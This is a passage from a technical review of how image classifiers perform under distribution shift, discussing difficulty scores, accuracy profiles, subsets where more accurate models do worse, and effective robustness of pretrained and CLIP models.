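CINIC-10 had the highest error rate among low-scoring images and CIFAR-10.1 the lowest, which fits this explanation. Şimşek and colleagues mainly blame the wrong labels in CINIC-10. But someone has to look at the images to tell wrong labels from misleading cues, because both produce confident answers that don't match the label, and the scores can't separate them.

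Noise in the scores also makes the predictions too optimistic. Suppose, in the same example, that the score puts a fifth of the easy images in the high-scoring band and a fifth of the hard ones in the low-scoring band. Measured accuracy is then 92% in the low-scoring band and 73% in the high-scoring band, and the predicted accuracy after the shift is about 84%, while the true accuracy is still 77%. A score unrelated to difficulty would predict no drop. A prediction that is too high may therefore result from a poor score rather than from confident mistakes.

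The predictions also depended on which epoch the entropies came from. Entropies from very early epochs made the predictions too low, and those from late epochs made them too high. Epoch 5, when the loss on the test images began to rise, worked best. Identifying that epoch does not require labels for the shifted images, but finding that it gives the best predictions did. This finding should be confirmed on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

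These results support the mixture account for CIFAR-10.1, where a change in proportions explains a large part of the drop. They are weaker evidence against the rival explanation than they may seem, because the score separates confident errors from hesitant ones, and misleading cues can cause both. High-scoring images can also contain misleading cues if those cues point to several classes at once. For example, a white background is common in CIFAR-10's pictures of cars, ships, birds and deer.

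The experiments are also far from current practice. Şimşek and colleagues trained without data augmentation to study the training images as they are, and their ResNet-18 networks reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They made more than twice as many errors as the VGG network that Recht and colleagues tested, which reached 93%. Some high-scoring images might have been easy for networks trained in the usual way. All three shifted sets were also closely related to CIFAR-10.

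### From small models to large ones

In *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, Albiero, Mehta and colleagues (2023) applied the confusion score to ImageNet. Calculating the score for a very large model requires a lot of compute, so they asked whether a smaller model's scores could identify the images that large models would misclassify. They trained three ResNet-50 networks for 100 epochs, used them to score the validation images, and compared the scores with the errors of 18 published models, including ResNets, RegNets (another family of convolutional networks) and vision transformers.

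All 18 models made more errors as the scores rose. Larger models, and models pretrained on much more data, made fewer errors across the whole range. The order of difficulty therefore carried over to some extent, but the stronger models correctly classified many images that confused ResNet-50. The researchers' claim that the confusing examples are confusing for all the architectures is true only in the sense that every model's error rate rises with the score.

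Albiero and colleagues also computed scores with two larger networks, ResNet-152 and a large RegNet. The ResNet-50 ranking of images agreed strongly with the ResNet-152 ranking and slightly less with the RegNet ranking. The two ResNets agreed most closely on the lowest and highest scores. Many images had a lower score with ResNet-152 than with ResNet-50, as one would expect if images keep the same order of difficulty but are easier for a more capable model.

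Giving hard images more weight in training changed little. Albiero and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a method that focuses on the group with the highest error. The model's error rate fell from 81.9% to 80.6% on images with difficulty scores above 5, and rose from 25.0% to 25.8% on images with scores below 5.

The study doesn't test whether hard images stay hard under distribution shift, because all its images came from the original ImageNet data. It also reports only average errors at each score, so it can't show whether every model misclassified the same images. The models are from 2023 or earlier. If most of the images that the strongest classifiers of 2026 get wrong are mislabelled, a small model's uncertainty may be a poor predictor of those classifiers' remaining errors.

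### The same picture before and after a change

Difficulty scores can also help test whether an image that is hard before an alteration is still hard afterwards. An image's margin is the correct class's lead over its closest competitor in the network's output. If an alteration reduces every margin by about the same amount, the images with the smallest margins should be misclassified first, which is one reason to expect hard images to stay hard.

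Noise provides a simple mathematical case. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, calculate the chance that a classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel receives random noise of strength σ. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is

Φ(c/(σ|u|)),

where c is the lead of the chosen class and |u| measures how quickly the lead changes as the pixels change. In a linear classifier |u| is the same for every image, so a smaller lead always means a higher risk of failure.

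In a neural network, the slope |u| differs from image to image, so an image with a larger lead can be less stable under noise. With σ = 1, and using the formula as a local approximation, the answer for an image with a lead of 2 and a slope of 1 stays the same 98% of the time, while the answer for an image with a lead of 4 and a slope of 4 stays the same only 84% of the time. In experiments on trained networks, Han and colleagues found that the network's confidence score was a poor estimate of how often its answer stayed the same under noise. The most fragile images tended to have neutral colours and objects that blended into the background. Their measure counts any unchanged answer as a success, even a wrong one, so it measures stability more than difficulty.

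In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) ran the closest test of the margin idea on ordinary alterations. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to three pixels in each direction, and counted how many of the altered copies a network still classified correctly. They tested three network designs on each of three datasets of small images. About 42% of CIFAR-10's test images were fragile, meaning that a network classified fewer than three-quarters of the altered copies correctly.

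Fragility was partly shared across networks. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images, any two networks differed by less than 20 percentage points in the share of the image's versions they classified correctly. In the other two datasets, the figures were 76% (clothing) and 81% (house numbers). Fragile images tended to lie closer to the boundary between classes in the network's internal representation.

A network's confidence on the original picture only partly predicted whether the image was fragile. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues flagged 1,424 low-confidence images, and 1,218 of them (86%) were fragile. That is much better than chance, since about half of this network's test images were fragile. But their counts imply that the flagged images included only about a quarter of all the fragile ones. The network had classified many of the others correctly and confidently before the alteration.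 Some of the 1,218 were also images that the network had already got wrong, so they don't help show which correct answers fail first.

Deliberate tampering gives a similar but less relevant result. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) ranked CIFAR-10 images by a difficulty score based on pixel gradients, then altered them slightly to mislead the network as much as possible. Accuracy was lower on images ranked as harder, in both the training and test sets. This result is partly built into the score, because large pixel gradients mean that small changes have a large effect. Baldock and colleagues avoid some of this overlap by using prediction depth, and also found that smaller alterations could change the network's answer on images with greater prediction depth. Neither result shows what happens under fog or an unfamiliar style, which are not designed to cause errors.

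How far accuracy drops on an image also depends on how the image is changed. Li compared the same cut-out objects on flat grey and on different photographic backgrounds. Across the 20 classifiers used to choose the hardest pairing, mean accuracy on airplanes was 4 points lower on clouds than on grey, but 51 points lower on buildings. Accuracy on trucks barely fell against the sky but fell 21 points against the sea, while accuracy on dogs fell no more than about 2 points on any background. A single difficulty score for each object can't describe these drops because they vary with the background. However, the figures are class averages, so they don't show whether the airplanes that were hardest on grey were also the hardest on buildings.

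ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P would both allow a more direct test. ImageNet-C pairs clean pictures with corrupted versions. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation picture into a sequence of slightly changed copies, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. They designed both collections to measure how models perform overall.

*CNS-Bench* comes closer by making the change gradual. It uses an image generator to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then increases the strength of 14 shifts, including snow, fog and cartoon style, while keeping each picture's main structure. It records a failure point for each image and classifier, which is the lowest strength at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. The number of failures rose gradually under snow, but many classifiers failed abruptly at about the same strength of cartoon style, possibly because they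 began to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. Even a picture with a large margin could fail early if the shift adds evidence for another class rather than only weakening the evidence for the right one.

The models' ranking could also change with the strength of the shift. When the shift was toward a painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other models at low strengths but worse at high ones. A single skill number for each model can't easily explain this, though it doesn't show that the images' order of difficulty changed.

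No published study appears to have tested directly whether images with the smallest clean margins fail first under ImageNet-C's corruptions or CNS-Bench's gradual shifts. CNS-Bench reports how failure points are distributed across images but doesn't relate them to clean margins. A direct test would measure margins with one group of models and failure points with another, so that chance errors in one group could not create a false link between the two. It would also have to exclude images that the models misclassify before any change. A test using CNS-Bench would need to check the discarded images too, because the benchmark's automatic filter wrongly removed about 12% of the valid images in a hand-labelled sample, and some of those may have been the hardest.

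## Images on which more accurate models do worse

The strongest evidence against a single scale of difficulty comes from images that more accurate models consistently miss more often than less accurate ones.

### Accuracy profiles

Kaplun and colleagues looked for images on which more accurate models do worse by using a curve they call an accuracy profile. The profile shows how the chance that a model gets an image right varies with the model's overall accuracy on a test set. They estimated it by training the same network many times and testing it at intervals during training. On ImageNet they used ten random seeds for each of three architectures. On CIFAR-10 they used 50 runs per network, each on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. A "more accurate" model in these experiments is therefore usually the same kind of network later in training.

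They sort images into four types.

| Type | Chance of a correct answer | Rule, where p is overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | High even for weak models | Profile is closest to the line A(p) = 1 |
| Hard | Low even for the best models | Profile is closest to A(p) = 0 |
| Compatible | About the same as overall accuracy | Profile is closest to A(p) = p |
| Non-monotone | Falls over part of the range | Non-monotonicity score is above 0.1 |

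The non-monotonicity score adds up all the falls in a profile and ignores the rises:

score = ∫ max(0, −A′(p)) dp,

where A′(p) is the slope of the profile. If the chance of a correct answer climbs from 20% to 70%, drops to 40% and recovers to 60%, the score is 0.3.

Kaplun and colleagues report that a significant fraction of the images in standard datasets is non-monotone, and that the split among the four types is similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The share of non-monotone images depends on the threshold and on noise. Noise can only raise the non-monotonicity score, and when the chance of a correct answer is estimated from ten networks, one network switching from right to wrong lowers the estimate by 0.1.

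Similar profiles appear in and out of distribution. A shed painted like a school bus is easy for ResNet-50 even though the image is out of distribution. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A contain fewer compatible images than ImageNet and are progressively harder, in that order. This fits the mixture account, in which a shift changes the proportions of different groups of images. The mixture formula holds even if a model's accuracy on one group falls as its overall accuracy rises.

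The skill-and-difficulty model doesn't allow accuracy on an image to fall as models become more skilled, because more skill raises the chance of success on every image. In item response theory, such an image would need a negative multiplier on skill, like an exam question that good students miss more often than weak ones. Examiners usually suspect that the answer key is wrong for such a question.

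Kaplun and colleagues found images that were harder than average for weak networks and easier than average for strong ones. The skill-and-difficulty model predicts some of these surprising cases, because on the probit scale the chance of classifying a single image correctly rises more steeply with skill than the average chance over a varied test set does.

More accurate models can do worse on an image for several reasons. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "Dalmatian" but also shows a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, and they name it instead of the dog. In another image, weak networks mistake corn cobs for a honeycomb. Somewhat better networks rule out a honeycomb but can't yet identify the corn, so they are less certain than the weak ones.

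### A test set that reverses the trend

Wrong labels also produce falling profiles. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a network that gets better at recognising cats will score worse on it. To show that correctly labelled images can have the same effect, Kaplun and colleagues built a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. They kept only the CINIC-10 test images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, which should remove most wrong or ambiguous labels. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, calculated each remaining image's non-monotonicity score, and took the 100 highest-scoring images in each of the ten classes.

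As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by nearly 20 points, which a single scale of difficulty can't explain. The same thing happened with DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to choose the images, so the reversal isn't just an accident of the ResNet-18 runs.

CIFAR-10-Neg is an extreme selection of about 1% of CINIC-10's test images, and the networks in the study were far less accurate than the best CIFAR-10 classifiers. Kaplun and colleagues don't mention removing the CIFAR-10 images that CINIC-10 contains, so some of its 1,000 images may be in-distribution. That would weaken CIFAR-10-Neg as an example of distribution shift, but not as evidence against a single scale of difficulty.

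The reversal disappeared with pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, and CLIP models, did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. CLIP's success is partly due to how the dataset was made, because the candidate images were selected using a CLIP model. The ImageNet networks may have seen some of the images during pretraining, since most of CINIC-10 comes from ImageNet. But pretraining also removed nearly all the falling profiles on CIFAR-10's own test set, where neither explanation applies. The falls therefore depend on what a network has learned as well as on the image.

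### Searching large test sets for reversals

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for much larger groups of such images in standard benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

It starts from a table of answers. Let Z_ij be 1 if model i classifies shifted image j correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let s_j be 1 if image j belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then

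a_i = Σ_j Z_ij s_j / Σ_j s_j.

For a chosen subset size S, the goal is to make the correlation between the models' ID accuracies and their subset accuracies as low as possible, with both on the probit scale. There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusts the values step by step to minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

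The second term, with weight λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

The researchers trained between 944 and 4,200 image models per dataset, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers. They used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the search, and 20% only to measure the final correlation.

An invented test set with three groups of images shows how an ordinary upward trend can hide a reversal.

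| Group | Share of images | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier for better models | 70% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Harder for better models | 20% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Hard for all models | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole test set | 100% | 56% | 61% | 66% | 71% |

Overall accuracy rises steadily from A to D, although D does far worse than A on a fifth of the images.

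Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table below gives their results for wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita), photographs from several collections (VLCS), sketches (PACS), chest X-rays and tumour samples. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few unusual models influence it less. The last column is for the same number of images, but these are the ones that the most models misclassified.

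| Shifted test set | Correlation, all images | Selected images | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, most often missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 10,000 of 71,433 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
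| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

For the 55,000 X-rays, the paper also plots one set of models with a correlation of −0.60, compared with 0.86 for all the X-rays. Both versions show a reversal, but it looks weaker in the detailed results.

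### Hard for all models, or harder for better ones

Images that are hard for all models are a different group from images that are harder for better models. In small sets of the images that models missed most often, the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on those images was usually close to zero. For the 1,000 most-missed X-rays, for example, it was 0.00, while OODSelect found 1,000 X-rays with a correlation of −0.93. A correlation near zero is expected when almost every model fails, because the models' accuracies on those images hardly differ. A strong negative correlation requires images that weaker models often get right.

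The groups overlap somewhat in larger sets. The correlation was −0.44 among the 7,500 most-missed X-rays and −0.51 among the 500 most-missed tumour samples from hospital 5. Still larger sets of most-missed images include most of the test set, and the correlation becomes positive again, as the last column shows for the 55,000 X-rays.

The distinction also depends on which models are in the testbed. In the invented example, model D misses 60% of the images in the reversing group, so many of them would count as hard in a testbed made up only of models like D. Adding weaker models would show that many of these images are easy to get right. A list of images that the best models miss can therefore mix images that weaker models also miss with images that weaker models get right.

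### Whether the search creates the reversal

With tens of thousands of images to choose from, an optimiser could easily find a subset on which better models do worse by chance. The main safeguard is testing the subset on held-out models, since a chance pattern in one group of models shouldn't recur in another. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets, and subsets that OODSelect chose separately at different sizes overlapped more than chance would explain. The search also found little reversal in PACS, so it doesn't produce a large one on every dataset.

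The held-back models could still be closely related to the ones used to choose the images. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with different architecture families in the two groups, such as ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other. They report that the correlations weakened but the conclusions did not change, and give the X-rays as their example. If all these models shared a single scale of difficulty, no subset of any size should have reversed the trend for new models. The X-ray results are therefore strong evidence against an exact single scale.

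Some of the other reversals are less convincing when measured by rank correlation. The rank correlations are positive for PACS and hospital 5, so a few models with unusual accuracies may account for much of the reversal there. On Terra Incognita, the rank correlation is weak for 1,000 images but reaches −0.54 for 1,500.

The size of a subset also overstates how many images get harder for better models. In the invented example, only 20% of the images do, but a subset with a downward trend can contain just under half of the test set. Besides those 20%, it can include the 10% that every model misses, which don't affect the trend, and almost 20% from the ordinary group, whose gains nearly cancel the losses. Likewise, not all of the 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the test set, get harder as models improve.

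Public accounts of the work don't make this distinction. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. A negative correlation doesn't imply that the best model becomes the worst. At a correlation of −0.30, which is the basis for the 6% figure, the best model can still rank well above last. The correlations also don't show how much accuracy is lost, since a two-point loss can produce the same correlation as a 20-point loss.

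### Misleading cues and wrong labels

Spurious correlations are the main alternative to difficulty as an explanation for errors under shift, and they explain why more accurate models might do worse, which difficulty alone does not. Suppose one animal appears mostly in daylight in the training photographs. A model that relies on daylight will score higher on similar photographs and lower on pictures taken at night, so the model with the higher ID accuracy may be the one that relies more on daylight. Şimşek and colleagues' airplanes over the sea may be another case, although a confident error doesn't by itself show that accuracy falls as models improve.

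The images that OODSelect chose are consistent with this explanation. In Terra Incognita they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out include centred bobcats in daylight. In the X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But the chosen X-rays differed only modestly from the full test set. One category of pleural condition made up 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the full set. Language and vision models that were asked what set the chosen images apart gave inconsistent descriptions, such as "frost" and "motion blur", which didn't link a cue to a class. The main evidence for misleading cues in these datasets is therefore that more accurate models do worse on the chosen images.

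Unfamiliar appearance doesn't explain the reversals either. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images farthest from the training images in CLIP's internal representation, the correlation was often positive, meaning that more accurate models tended to do better on those images.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out, especially with only two classes. A model that classifies 70% of X-rays correctly, whether or not their labels are right, will match the label on only 30% of the mislabelled ones, and a model that classifies 90% correctly will match only 10%. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled images even without a misleading cue. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their method doesn't confuse misleading cues with general difficulty, such as uniform label noise, because the most-missed images show almost no correlation. That argument applies to labels that every model misses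 about equally often, which isn't the case here. The negative correlation among the 7,500 most-missed X-rays is what one might expect if some of them were mislabelled.

The reversal on X-rays is not explained by the better models answering "no finding" more often. That would cause a reversal on X-rays with an abnormality, so the subset would have a smaller share of X-rays labelled "no finding" than the full test set. The shares were almost the same, at 39% in the subset and 38% in the full test set.

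### Reversals across whole test sets

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) give evidence that doesn't depend on choosing images. They used tumour samples from several hospitals and started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new seeds and stopping after one to ten epochs. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

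In most of the ten networks, longer training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy on the new hospital's samples. The pattern was clearer among the more varied last layers, where OOD accuracy first rose and then fell as ID accuracy increased. The skill-and-difficulty model rules out such a reversal over a whole test set.

Teney and colleagues show how a study can miss this trade-off. When they kept only the last layers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The plot showed only a vertical band of models with nearly the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Many studies keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, which removes the models that would reveal the trade-off. Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, because different architectures can learn similar things from the same data. Pooling may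 also explain why Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive trend across their 944 tumour models. A large and varied set of models can show an upward trend even if OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises within individual networks.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five other datasets, but only two of those four contain images. One is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose test images reverse the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds. Because the cue is known, Waterbirds is the clearest example of the rival explanation, though also the least natural. The other dataset consists of yearbook portraits from different periods. Its trend was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common inverse patterns are.

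They also prove that adding a misleading feature to a linear regression can improve its predictions in distribution and worsen them out of distribution. An invented example in the same setting shows why. Let y be the number to predict, equal to a reliable feature x plus random noise, where x and the noise each have variance 1. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 on any data. Now add a feature z, which equals y plus separate noise of variance v. If v is 0.25 in the training data, the best model predicts 0.2x + 0.8z, and its error is

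0.04 + 0.64v.

Using z reduces the error from 1 to 0.20 in distribution. If z becomes much noisier after the shift, with v = 4, using it raises the error from 1 to 2.60. If v rises only to 1, the error is 0.68, so z still helps. The trade-off appears only when v exceeds 1.5, so a misleading cue can cause a reversal under a large shift but not under a mild one. This agrees with Teney and colleagues' informal ordering, which places rebuilt test sets such as ImageNetV2 among the mild shifts, where ID and OOD accuracy rise together.

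A misleading cue alone may not be enough to make more accurate models do worse on new data. For *Accuracy on the wrong line*, researchers trained more than 400 networks to identify objects in satellite images, using training data in which geographic region was correlated with class. When they also corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised those labels, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. With the same regional cue but clean labels, the two accuracies were positively correlated. They were also positively correlated, though more weakly, when the networks hadn't fully memorised the corrupted labels.

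*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found a similar turning point in a related task, recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes a model knows. Performance rose with in-distribution accuracy at first, then fell among the most accurate models.

None of these experiments shows that the strongest current classifiers have the same reversals. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models on the images chosen by OODSelect, the correlations were all positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour samples. They caution against reading this as robustness. The original and shifted images may both have been out-of-distribution for the models, which hadn't been trained specifically on either. Or the models may have seen both during training, since many of these datasets are public.

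## Training data and the order of difficulty

More accurate models did worse on the images that OODSelect chose, but vision-language models trained on web data didn't show this reversal. Whether an image is hard may therefore depend on a model's training data. If difficulty is instead a property of the image, training on different data should change a model's overall accuracy, but models of equal accuracy should still miss the same images. If difficulty does depend on training data, a model trained on different data should get right some images that equally accurate models miss, and its accuracy after a shift may depart from the usual trend.

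### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced a measure of such departures. A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the testbed's trend predicts from its ID accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β is the trend. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the trend on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with log(a/(1 − a)) and straightens the trend about as well as the probit scale does. Their fit is

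logit of new accuracy = 0.9225 × logit of original accuracy − 0.4896.

A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The formula predicts a logit of 0.789 on ImageNetV2, or 68.8% accuracy. If the model scores 72% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is about 3.2 points. Another model might score 90% on ImageNet and 82.3% on ImageNetV2. It loses less accuracy than the first model (7.7 points against 8), but its effective robustness is zero because the trend predicts exactly that loss.

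Few models have much effective robustness. In the original testbed of 204 ImageNet models, the main high-accuracy exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet's training set, though some models trained on extra data stayed on the trend. The amount of data alone can't explain the exceptions, since models trained on random subsets of ImageNet also stay on the trend.

### Pretrained models during fine-tuning

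Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning, whereas most earlier studies had looked only at finished models. They fine-tuned networks, many from the Big Transfer (BiT) family, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The largest pretraining dataset was JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

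The pretrained networks rose above the trend, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell back towards it, even while their ID and OOD accuracies kept improving. Networks that started from random values stayed close to the trend throughout. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a pretrained network had no advantage left on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why those two sets differ from ImageNetV2.

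Forgetting ImageNet doesn't seem to explain why pretrained networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. As a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more of its effective robustness. Effective robustness also rose and then fell when only the last layer was trained. In that case the network's internal features can't change, so the loss must come from how the last layer uses them.

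Pretraining on more JFT images raised the peak until it levelled off at about 32 million images. Larger and more varied datasets generally gave higher peaks too. But on wildlife-camera photographs, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed near their own trend throughout fine-tuning, with no rise and fall. That trend was above the one for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear benefit, while 5,000 gave almost none. Cutting the variety within each class by up to a factor of three made no difference.

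Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects also gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though the task was to recognise animals. At least on this task, the benefit doesn't seem to come from having already seen the things that are hard to recognise. Ramanujan and colleagues used a score that weights rare and common species equally, and they tested a different shift, so their results don't directly contradict those of Andreassen and colleagues, but they do make it doubtful that variety is always what matters.

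### Images that every older model missed

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models also fail on different images than other models do by looking at the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that no model in their testbed classified correctly. The most accurate of the effectively robust models, a BiT network pretrained on JFT, got about 10% of them (237 images) right. A zero-shot CLIP model got about 8% right. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get two or three images right.

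The 237 images came from 198 classes, with no more than three in any class, so the network wasn't just better than the others at recognizing a few kinds of object. The researchers inspected all 237 and found no pattern.

BiT at its peak and zero-shot CLIP also had higher dominance probabilities on ImageNet than any model in the testbed. Dominance probability measures how often a weaker model is right where a better one is wrong. BiT's values returned to the usual range by the end of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of CLIP still had higher values than standard models, although its effective robustness was close to zero, so a model can make unusual errors and still follow the trend.

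Andreassen and colleagues found that the effectively robust models still satisfied one of Mania and Sra's two assumptions, the limit on the shift, but not the other, the ordering. They conclude that the testbed's models share one scale of difficulty and that effectively robust models have a different one, probably because pretraining exposed them to images unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

"Another scale" may be too strong. The best model still missed nine out of ten of the images that every model in the testbed had got wrong, so the two scales must largely agree on the hardest images. The 237 images are also less than 0.5% of ImageNet's test set, so images like these probably account for only a small part of the advantage. Most of it must then come from images that some ordinary models get right.

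### Training on easy or hard images

Andreassen and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the fine-tuning data. They used the C-score to select the 5,000 easiest and 5,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10's training set, and selected another 5,000 at random, with 500 images per class in each set. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, once from random weights and once after pretraining on ImageNet. In both cases, the hardest images gave the most effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 and the easiest gave the least. But networks trained only on the hardest images ended with lower CIFAR-10 accuracy than those trained on random images.

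The researchers suggest two explanations. The hard training images may resemble CIFAR-10.1 more closely than the easy ones do, because CIFAR-10.1 seems to contain more hard images than CIFAR-10. Or the hard images may be more varied than the easy ones, and variety in pretraining also tended to raise effective robustness. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and each setting had only one training run.

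A change in the proportion of hard images would be enough to produce this result. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the original test images are hard and 30% of the new ones are.

| Network | Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on hard images | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 24% | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| Trained on hard images | 75% | 60% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

If ordinary networks define the trend, the second network has an effective robustness of 8 points. Yet the same group of images is still harder for it, and its accuracy on each group is the same in both test sets. Effective robustness therefore shows that a single skill number can't describe every model, but not that the order of difficulty has changed. Showing that would require comparisons of single images, such as the 237.

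The invented network's gain comes with lower accuracy on easy images, and real networks had a similar problem. When Andreassen and colleagues trained an accurate network further on hard images, its effective robustness rose but its ID accuracy fell. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones did not change effective robustness. None of their methods produced a model with both high accuracy and high effective robustness.

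### Why CLIP departs from the trend

CLIP learns from pictures and their captions through contrastive learning. One network represents the picture and another the text, and training moves the two representations closer together if the picture and text match and further apart if they don't. To classify a picture without further training, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".

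One of OpenAI's CLIP models scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The fit above predicts 50.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is about 5.6 points. The cause could be training with language, the contrastive method, the text prompts used in testing, the size of the training set (400 million image-text pairs) or the kinds of pictures in it.

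In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these candidates separately. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images and trained CLIP on them. These models roughly followed the trend of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, despite learning from language. The researchers then took 15 million captioned web pictures, trained a network on the pictures alone, and fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This procedure matched CLIP's performance without any language model. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more varied training pictures are the main cause and that the other factors contribute little or nothing. Language helps indirectly, because captions make it possible to use varied pictures that nobody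 has labelled.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this robustness inside the networks. In many robust CLIP models, a few components of the final representation had values far above the average. No model without effective robustness had such components, and fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened them. This correlation doesn't explain how the components would help with hard images. Crabbé and colleagues also found that most fine-tuned CLIP models kept a substantial part of their effective robustness on average across five shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

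The size of CLIP's advantage depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on the same kind of captioned web pictures that Fang and colleagues used. On ImageNetV2, the CLIP models were more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models were more robust when the ID test set was drawn from the web pictures. Each group did relatively badly on the other group's data, so using that data as the ID test set lowered the OOD accuracy that the trend predicted and made the group look more robust.

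Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y:

logit of OOD accuracy = w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b.

Shi and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 when judged by CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 points when ImageNet accuracy was also taken into account. CLIP's gains also shrank, which makes it less likely that CLIP has a general ability to cope with unfamiliar images. The results are compatible with the order of difficulty differing between models, since each model would find images like those in its training data easier.

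### Overlap with the test images

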